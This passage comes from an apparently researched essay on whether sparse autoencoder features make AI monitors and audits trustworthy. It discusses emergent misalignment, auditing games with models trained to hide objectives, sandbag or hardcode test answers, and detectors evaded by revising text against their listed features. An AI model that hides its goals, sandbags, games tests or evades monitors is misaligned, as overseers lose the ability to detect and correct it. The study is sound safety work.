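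Bricken and colleagues' Arabic-script feature fits this pattern because it does not activate on some instances of the prefix "al-". Kantamneni and colleagues' "living room" feature had an AUROC of only 0.64 on French prompts, which shows that a feature's activity can differ greatly from its label, although nobody has shown that absorption was the cause.

Absorption makes the absence of a feature from an audit record hard to interpret. An auditor who searched a year of warnings for "credentials" would miss the messages about SSH keys. A monitor could miss them too, if it gave weight to the general feature and had no SSH keys in its training data. In the example, a raw probe along the direction c would avoid this problem because it scores both kinds of message as 1. An auditor with access to the stored activations could use such a direction to check a search by feature label.

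### Another training run, other reasons

The features also depend on the random seed used to train the SAE. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports that Paulo and Belrose trained the same SAE with different seeds and found that only about 30% of the features were shared between runs. If the ten features beside a warning were typical, about three of them would have a counterpart in an SAE trained with another seed. The features a monitor relies on may be more stable than average, but a developer would have to measure this.

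An audit record remains reproducible as long as the company keeps the same SAE, because the same activation always produces the same features. But if the company retrains the SAE, old and new records may list different features for the same behaviour, so an auditor who sees a feature disappear from the warnings after retraining can't conclude that the agent has changed. Each record should therefore identify the version of the SAE that produced it.

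An auditor could also explain the same warning with two or more SAEs. A reason that appears each time deserves more confidence than one that appears only once. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that recurrence alone doesn't prove the label is correct.

Routine changes to the probe can also change which features seem to explain a warning. *Decodability is Not Causality* trained a logistic regression probe, the most common type in studies of SAE monitors, first without a penalty on large weights and then with three increasingly strong penalties. Accuracy on the training data was at least 98% each time. The paper then compared the 30 most important SAE features of each penalised probe with those of the unpenalised one. The reported overlaps correspond to about 23, 18 and 4 shared features.

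They left this probe out of the main experiments because the list of features it relies on was so unstable. An operator could make a harmless-looking adjustment that leaves nearly all warnings the same but changes most of the reasons shown with them.

### Choosing an SAE by its benchmark scores

If the explanation depends on which SAE is used, an operator might choose the one with the best benchmark scores. Chanin tested how far such scores can be trusted, using six tests from SAEBench, the standard collection, which he helped write. He ran each test five times on the same SAE and tracked the scores during training. He also checked three kinds of test against the known answers for SAEs trained on artificial data.

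The repeated runs show how far apart two SAEs' scores must be before the difference is likely to be real:

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting concepts from five features, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Predicting a feature's activity from its label | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Removing a misleading cue from a probe, ten features | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Damaging one probe but not related ones, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

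An operator choosing between SAEs with label scores of 0.84 and 0.85 should therefore treat them as equal. The most reliable test, in the first row, comes from Kantamneni and colleagues' study. Chanin attributes its reliability to its many datasets and a better way of setting the probes' penalty.

The two tests at the bottom of the table did badly. With 500 features, their scores fell as the SAEs received more training. On artificial data, an SAE with perfect features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on the test that removes a misleading cue. When Chanin used ten features, scores on the test that damages one probe had almost no correlation with how well an SAE had recovered the known features.

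These failures matter for monitoring because removing a misleading cue is one of the main reasons to inspect a monitor's features. Developers can still remove one successfully, as Marks and his colleagues did with gender in biographies. But a high score on this benchmark is no reason to expect an SAE to be good for removing such cues.

Chanin couldn't check the label test against known features, because his artificial features have no meaning to describe in words. The test gives nearly the same score each time, but the partly random SAEs show that an SAE can score high without learning much. The score is also an average over randomly chosen features, so a score of 0.84 could include a few labels that are no better than guessing, and an operator's monitor may rely on the features with those labels.

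### Checking what the reconstruction preserves

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, propose a certificate for whether an SAE preserves enough information at a given layer. They replace the layer's activation with the SAE's reconstruction, run the rest of the model and measure how well it predicts text. This gives an upper bound on the original model's prediction loss:

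model's loss ≤ loss with the reconstruction + average change in loss + Δη

Here η is the share of texts that need a feature not seen in an earlier sample, and Δ is the range of possible losses, about 17 bits for Llama-3-8B. The certificate also adds a margin that shrinks as the number of test texts grows. An SAE passes if the bound is below the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens, which is 16.97 bits for this model.

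The results on Llama-3-8B depend strongly on the layer. The model's own loss is 5.29 bits, and the last column is for a stricter version of the certificate:

| Layer | Same most likely next token | Loss with the reconstruction | Lowest possible bound | Texts needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8% | 15.71 | 26.29 | Never passes |
| 12 | 14.7% | 12.13 | 19.32 | Never passes |
| 16 | 18.1% | 10.72 | 17.05 | Never passes |
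| 20 | 36.2% | 8.73 | 12.52 | 450,000 |
| 30 | 67.0% | 6.21 | 7.17 | 10,000 |

The measurements are more useful to an operator than the pass mark. At layer 12, the reconstruction adds 6.84 bits of loss, which the bound counts twice, once in the loss with the reconstruction and once as the change in loss. The layer therefore fails even though the model still predicts text much better than uniform guessing. At layer 30, the SAE passes even though the model's most likely next token changes in a third of cases.

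These figures also show why experimenters have to keep the reconstruction error when they test a feature's effect on behaviour. If they replaced the activation at layer 12 with its reconstruction alone, the most likely next token would change in 85% of cases before they edited any feature.

The poor results in early layers may be partly due to how the test was run. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept a fixed number of the strongest features per token, even for SAEs that may have been trained with a different rule. The choice of layer mattered much less on GPT-2 Small, so operators would have to run the check on their own model and SAE.

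Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal say that their certificate doesn't cover the meaning or causal role of individual features. It also can't guarantee that a monitor's signal is preserved, because cheating or harmful intent is rare in ordinary text and has little effect on the average loss.

### How much a monitor has to explain

Defenders of SAEs can reply that a monitor's explanation doesn't always have to describe the model's reasoning. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a feature can be useful even when the account of its role in the model is wrong. For example, the features in Rakuten's personal-data filter don't need to explain the agent's behaviour. An operator would only need to know what in the message triggered the filter, which requires correct labels and a correct account of the score.

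This reply is weaker for monitors of an agent's decisions. Tatsat and Shater interpret the Tool-Need score as a signal that the agent fails to act on. To support that interpretation, they would have to remove the relevant features while the agent is working and show that this changes its decisions more than removing comparable features does.

Defenders could also argue that a concept is represented by a group of features rather than by a single one. *Sanity Checks* finds that trained SAEs predict a concept from five features only about three to seven percentage points more accurately than the best random baseline. It adds that researchers label and edit features one at a time, so an SAE whose features made sense only in groups would not suit this practice. In monitoring, an operator's screen could partly address this mismatch by grouping related features and showing their combined contribution.

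In practice, an operator needs trustworthy labels only for the features the probe uses, not for the whole dictionary. For a probe with 128 features, testing each label on 100 texts would take 12,800 predictions, which a small language model could make with little compute. The developer could take the near-misses from the monitor's own traffic. If a label failed, the monitor could show that feature unlabelled beside the warning, so that the operator would see how much of the score had no tested explanation.

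## Whether the features help people find faults, and what else could do so

Even correct feature labels justify a loss of accuracy only if they help someone find a fault. How much they help depends partly on whether the operator already knows what to look for. A bank that worries about its agent leaking passwords can collect examples of leaks and train a probe on them, and in most comparisons probes trained on raw activations are more accurate than probes trained on features. But if the agent starts recommending one supplier over all others, and nobody at the bank has thought of this possibility, the bank has no examples to train on and no monitor that would raise a warning.

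### Concepts nobody has thought to look for

Peng and colleagues use this difference to explain why results with SAEs conflict. Kantamneni and colleagues' probes and the *AxBench* tests started from a named concept and measured how well each method could detect it or steer a model towards it, and SAEs did badly. They have done better when researchers were trying to discover the concept. In this argument, an "unknown" concept can be a familiar one whose relevance is unknown. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that it predicts which headlines people click on.

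One of the position paper's two main examples is a method for generating hypotheses about a collection of texts. It trains an SAE on numerical representations of the texts, picks the features that best predict an outcome such as clicks, and turns the features' labels into hypotheses. More of its hypotheses were statistically significant than those from topic models, counts of short phrases or a prompted language model, and human raters found them more helpful. The same five people developed the method and wrote the paper, so this evidence isn't independent of the argument.

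Flaws such as absorption and unstable dictionaries also do less harm in discovery than in detection. Once a feature has suggested that surprising headlines get more clicks, a researcher can have every headline marked for surprise and test the claim without the SAE. If the feature fails to activate on half of the surprising headlines, the test still gives the right answer, but a monitor built on that feature would miss those headlines.

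Some critics of SAEs accept much of this. In the discussion with Marks about the DeepMind study, one of its co-authors said that most good applications of SAEs were in generating hypotheses and discovery. Another participant thought it was unclear whether SAEs suggest better hypotheses than methods that need neither access to a model's internals nor expensive training beforehand.

Marks expects only about 35% of the value of interpretability research to come from problems nobody anticipated. He is more interested in faults that a developer can name but can't isolate with data. For example, a model that gives the answer it believes and a model that gives the answer its user believes will behave identically wherever the user is right. If the developer can't tell where users are wrong, no labelled examples can separate the two models, but readable features might. The co-author doubted that this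 situation would often arise in practice if developers put as much effort into collecting data as they would into interpretability.

### Persona features behind emergent misalignment

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used an SAE to investigate a fault in OpenAI's models. When developers fine-tune a model on bad answers in one narrow field, it can become malicious in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

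The researchers compared the model's features before and after fine-tuning, a method known as model diffing:

1. They ran both versions on the same 44 prompts and measured how much more active each of the SAE's 2.1 million features had become. They kept 1,000 candidates.
2. They added each candidate's direction to the original model's activations and checked whether the model turned malicious. They kept the ten features with the strongest effect, limiting incoherent answers to 10%.
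3. They read the texts on which those ten features were most active.

The most effective feature had the tenth-largest increase in activity. It responds to the speech of morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it "toxic persona". Several of the others concern sarcasm. Adding the toxic-persona direction made the original GPT-4o malicious, and subtracting it suppressed the behaviour in the fine-tuned versions. Testing the features' effects on behaviour matters because a dictionary of 2.1 million features will contain many whose activity changes during fine-tuning without affecting the behaviour.

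The feature's increase in activity separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones in this part of the study. It also gave an early sign of bad training data. When the researchers mixed correct and incorrect examples, the feature became substantially more active with 5% incorrect examples, while the misalignment score was still 0%. The evaluation detected misalignment only when incorrect examples reached 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data.

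A developer watching this feature would have learned something about the data that the evaluation didn't reveal, but the model trained on 5% bad data hadn't misbehaved in that evaluation. The signal would therefore be a correct warning for someone checking the data and possibly a false alarm for someone deciding whether to release the model.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with a single feature made aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of cases, and steering could also return misaligned models to nearly normal behaviour. The researchers searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This makes the features' meaning more plausible, but it also suggests that the features could cause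 false alarms. If a company fine-tuned a model to write dialogue for villains, the same features might become more active without any change in how the model treats its users.

The OpenAI study is only partly a case of finding an unknown fault. Wang and colleagues point out that they already knew about the misbehaviour, could reproduce it easily and had prompts that elicited it. Their fine-tuning was also brief and narrow, so the change was likely to stand out. When they repeated the first step using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 features with the largest increases. A developer who read all 100 labels could have noticed them, but would also have had to decide which to investigate. The researchers don't know how well the steering step would work without prompts that reveal the fault.

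The researchers say that the SAE let them make progress faster than simpler methods of finding directions in activation space, though they give no measured comparison. The advantage would also be mostly in discovering the toxic persona. Once the developer knows about it, a probe trained on examples of it may be the better monitor. In some of OpenAI's reasoning models, a "bad boy" persona appeared by name in the written reasoning, where a reader could find it without an SAE.

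### Accidental cues in a dataset

An operator can also use features to inspect a monitor's training examples. This is how Smith and colleagues at DeepMind noticed that only their harmless prompts contained questions. Marks used to count such discoveries in favour of SAEs, but has become less impressed because Kantamneni and colleagues found that ordinary linear probes could reveal accidental cues too. A developer can read the texts that a raw probe scores highest, as Goodfire did with its direction for cheating. If those texts are all instructions, harmful or not, the probe has probably learned to recognise instructions.

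A larger example comes from Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained detectors to tell human peer reviews of scientific papers from reviews written by GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B. The detectors were almost perfect, which made the researchers suspicious. The features gave them specific reasons for doubt:

| Feature's label, shortened | Human reviews | AI reviews |
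|---|---|---|
| Double colons after bold section headers | 11 | 54,293 |
| Opening square bracket in a list | 7 | 22,541 |
| Closing parenthesis followed by a full stop | 45,779 | 30 |
| "Seem" or "seems" used to express an opinion | 59,993 | 1,133 |

The first two rows count reviews by GPT-4o and Llama, respectively. An auditor who saw these labels would know that a change in formatting could defeat the detector, but it is less clear what the auditor should do about it. Dugan and colleagues argue that a formatting habit could be legitimate evidence if a model shows it consistently in many contexts, and they want a person to decide each case.

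An SAE may not have been necessary here. A classifier called gram2vec, which counts punctuation marks, parts of speech and common words, had an F1 of at least 99.4% on the same reviews. Its inputs already have names, so an auditor could look through its weights for formatting cues. Dugan and colleagues don't compare what auditors could learn from the two sets of features. Gram2vec was much less accurate on more varied text, where SAE features may be better able to show something that simple counts can't.

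### Audits of models with hidden behaviours

Auditing games are a harder test, because the investigators don't know what they are looking for. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a game in which one team trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective. The model exploited known biases in the reward model that scored its answers during training, and had learned not to reveal this. Other teams then investigated it using behavioural tests, interpretability tools and its training data.

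Three of the four teams found the objective, and the team that failed had no access to the training data. Marks, who worked on the game, says that semantic search, which finds documents by meaning instead of exact words, later proved a good baseline. He concludes that understanding the training data was easier than researchers had realised, so the game is weaker evidence that anyone needs an SAE. But a bank that uses another company's model usually can't search the model's training data, and would have to rely on its behaviour and internals. Four teams are also too few to separate the effect of one tool from the skill of the people using it.

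*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a later game with one team of investigators and ten models. It dealt with sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could on a test of its abilities. The paper reports that SAEs and probes showed promise only after the game, when the investigators knew the answers.

The warning is important because investigators who already know which models are at fault can find features in a large dictionary that match by chance. Suppose five of ten models are sandbagging. A feature that has nothing to do with sandbagging has a 1 in 252 chance of being more active in all five than in any of the others. In a dictionary of 100,000 such features, about 400 would separate the models perfectly by chance. Investigators would need new models, or a steering test like OpenAI's, to find out which features matter.

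In 2025 Bricken and other researchers made such audits repeatable by replacing the human teams with AI agents, which audited the model from the hidden-objective game. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, extended this approach to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations. Some versions learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from fictional documents describing it. All of them were further trained not to confess, by one of two methods.

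The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. After its investigation it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. The agent ran 16 audits per model with each tool, or 896 in total:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Batches of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
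| Batches of contexts in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Batches of prompts with the start of the answer already written | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without automatic batches | 34.5–35.0% |
| Records of earlier automated tests | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools needed no access to activations. They used a second language model to write up to 100 varied prompts at once, and the same techniques were useless to the agent without the second model's help. The SAE tool helped little on any of the four types of model.

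The design of that tool may explain part of the result. It ran the model on 50 fixed prompts, which the agent couldn't choose, and took the 50 most active features for each token at one layer. A language model then removed features about grammar, as well as tokens whose features had no common theme. The tool ranked features by how active they were rather than by how much their activity had changed from the original Llama. Many of the most active features presumably describe the prompt or ordinary assistant behaviour, and the agent had to find a hidden behaviour among them. OpenAI's comparison of two versions of a model removes many of these unrelated features, but a bank could use it only if it had both versions.

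The SAE helped noticeably with one model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE, whose features concerned AI governance and criticism of governments. If the SAE were useless, a difference this large in its favour would still occur by chance in a little under 1% of comparisons, so one case among 56 models isn't very surprising. The features were on the right topic, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But Sheshadri and colleagues had used this model, with 11 others, to tune the SAE tool, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of the 16 audits with each of three other tools.

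With another model, the SAE surfaced a relevant feature, but the agent didn't use it effectively. The model cheated on programming tasks by hardcoding the answers to tests, and one feature had a label about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of testing for hardcoded answers. It is much easier to connect that label to hardcoding if you already know that the model does it.

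A person might have learned more from the same labels than a small language model did. An operator who receives a warning also has an easier task than the agent, because the operator already knows from the warning what kind of fault to expect and where. *AuditBench* is therefore better evidence about SAEs as tools for discovery than about labels shown beside a warning. Its result is still poor for discovery, which Peng and colleagues consider the most promising use of SAEs.

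### Two tools built for inspection

Dugan and colleagues tried to make a whole classifier readable. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to recognise AI-generated text and trained SAEs on its activations at four layers. A language model then labelled the features, and the researchers kept only those whose labels predicted their activity on other texts with a rank correlation of at least 0.7. A linear classifier used the remaining features. They also tried the same method on Gemma without fine-tuning it.

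The table gives F1 scores in percent. All the SAE classifiers use only features that passed the label test:

| Detector | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data, COLING | Unfamiliar data, RAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Gemma | 98.0 | 75.2 | 89.3 |
| SAE features of fine-tuned Gemma | 96.8 | 75.4 | 93.2 |
| Features of original Gemma, SAE trained further on the task's texts | 91.0 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| Features of original Gemma, existing SAE | 89.4 | 80.9 | 89.8 |
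| gram2vec | 77.9 | 72.0 | 73.5 |

The SAE version of the fine-tuned model, made to be readable, scored 1.2 points lower than the original on familiar data. The gap looks larger when each detector may wrongly flag 5% of human texts, since the fine-tuned model then misses 1.1% of AI texts and the SAE version misses 3.3%. On RAID, the SAE version has a higher F1 but finds only 64.5% of AI texts at that false positive rate, compared with 74.9% for the fine-tuned model.

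The classifiers built on the original Gemma generalised much better to the unfamiliar COLING data. This could be due to the SAE features or to leaving Gemma unchanged, since fine-tuning may have made the model rely on peculiarities of the training texts. A raw probe on the original Gemma would distinguish these explanations, but Dugan and colleagues didn't include one.

Besides setting features to zero, the researchers tested the explanations by having a language model rewrite texts to remove only what each feature's label described. They then checked whether the detector's score changed as the feature's contribution predicted. The rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was about 0.8 on peer reviews with the label test in place, and 0.41 to 0.62 on general text. An operator could therefore trust the reasons for a verdict considerably more on a peer review than on an arbitrary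 web page. In an informal check, about half the labels were almost exactly right and the others were too broad to varying degrees.

The explanations also help people evade the detector. Asking a model to make AI texts sound more human changed at most 8.7% of the verdicts. When the model was given the list of active features and revised the texts over three rounds, it changed 60% to 100% of the verdicts, depending on the detector. This suggests that the lists are fairly complete. It also creates a problem for schools, since a student accused of cheating should be able to see the reasons, but other students could use them to avoid detection. A company monitoring its own agents could keep the explanations internal.

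SAEfarer is a tool for inspecting a text classifier that a company already has, so using it does not reduce the classifier's accuracy. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) applies it to a classifier that sorts news articles into four topics, using an SAE with 6,144 features. SAEfarer takes the articles that activate a feature and calculates, for example, what share of them are technology articles that the classifier wrongly labels as business. Users can then rank the features by this share. For each feature, the tool also shows example texts, the classifier's mistakes on them and a box for trying out new text. Kerrigan and colleagues note that the links between features and errors are correlations, so a feature that accompanies many errors may not cause them.

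They tested the tool with five PhD students who already knew about SAEs. After some training, each student explored the news classifier for 30 minutes and answered questions about the experience. The average usability score was 79 out of 100, which counts as "good". One student thought the quality of the SAE limited the tool. Some students found features with high error rates but couldn't tell from the short excerpts whether the classifier or the original label was wrong. Most wanted to see all the features active on a given text, which an operator would need beside a warning.

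### Whether operators decide better

None of these studies measured whether operators make better decisions with feature evidence than without it. The studies of monitors, including Tatsat and Shater's tool-call probes and Rakuten's personal-data filter, didn't measure this either. The students rated how usable SAEfarer was, but not whether it helped them find more errors. Dugan and colleagues tested their explanations with a language model's rewrites rather than with teachers or reviewers. *AuditBench* compared results with and without an SAE, but its investigator was an AI agent.

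Such a study wouldn't have to be large. Researchers could give reviewers real and false warnings from the same monitor and ask them to block or release each action. One group would see the warning and the conversation, a second would also see the main features, and a third would instead see features taken from unrelated warnings. If the third group became as confident as the second, the feature labels would be persuading people rather than informing them. To reliably detect an improvement from 70% to 80% correct decisions, the study would need about 290 independent decisions per group, and somewhat more if each reviewer makes many of them.

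A fourth group should see whatever an operator could get without an SAE. Otherwise the study might show only that some explanation is better than none.

### Explaining a raw probe without an SAE

After a raw probe raises a warning, an operator can use SAE features to explain its score. This preserves the probe's accuracy but can leave much of the score unexplained. A simpler method is to highlight the text. For a linear probe on averaged activations, the operator can colour each token by its own score to see which words triggered the warning, and these token scores account for the whole score. The highlighting doesn't show what the probe detected in those words, and it can mark the wrong words because a token's activation includes information from earlier tokens.

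An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them, so it gives its explanations in sentences. In *AuditBench*, oracles were among the two strongest tools that used activations, and did better than chat alone on eight of the 14 behaviours. They found the scepticism about AI regulation in 14 of 16 audits, compared with 8 for the SAE. But an operator can't calculate how much of a warning an oracle's answer explains, because the answer isn't a sum of contributions to a probe's score. Sheshadri and colleagues also asked each question five times to get varied descriptions, so an oracle may not give the same reason twice.

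The model's own neurons could become the most serious competitor to the features. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that most neurons in large language models are readable. According to the newsletter thezvi, his preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B treated the two "poles" of each neuron separately, apparently its positive and negative activations. About 90% of the poles had one main function, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

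Cammarata thinks researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. He now describes a well-known neuron in an image model, which seemed to respond to both cats and cars, as a detector of a V shape that the two share. He also argues that neurons acquire related meanings as they develop. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

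Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide some independent support in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They report that a transformer's MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as an SAE's, and use them to trace how a model produces its output. A short list of neurons can therefore be enough for such a trace, though people may not be able to interpret every neuron on it.

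For a monitor, neurons would have an attractive property. Each neuron adds its activation a_j times a fixed direction u_j to the residual stream. In models that add these contributions without rescaling them, a raw probe's score therefore splits into

w·h_ℓ + b = b + w·h_0 + Σ a_j(w·u_j) + w·A

where A is everything the attention layers have added. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a w·u_j of 0.3 adds 0.6 to the score. There is no reconstruction error and no SAE to train, and the neurons don't depend on a random seed chosen after the model was finished. But the attention term has no neuron labels, and the sum may run over a great many neurons that each contribute very little.

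The doubts about Cammarata's claim are about both the measurement and the conclusions drawn from it. thezvi calls the work solid but partly overstated, and warns that the figures behind the apparent jump from 1.7% to 90% readable neurons aren't directly comparable. Several interpretability researchers were much less excited than people outside the field. The audits are preliminary, and a detailed companion paper is still to come.

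The advice to keep looking for one idea that unites a neuron's examples is also risky, because a person with enough imagination can find a common theme in almost any list. An operator might learn little about a particular warning from a theme as broad as "V shapes". The labels of Cammarata's neurons therefore need the same tests as those of SAE features. Weak activations need particular attention, because a neuron with one clear main function can still contribute to a probe's score through an offshoot that its label doesn't cover.
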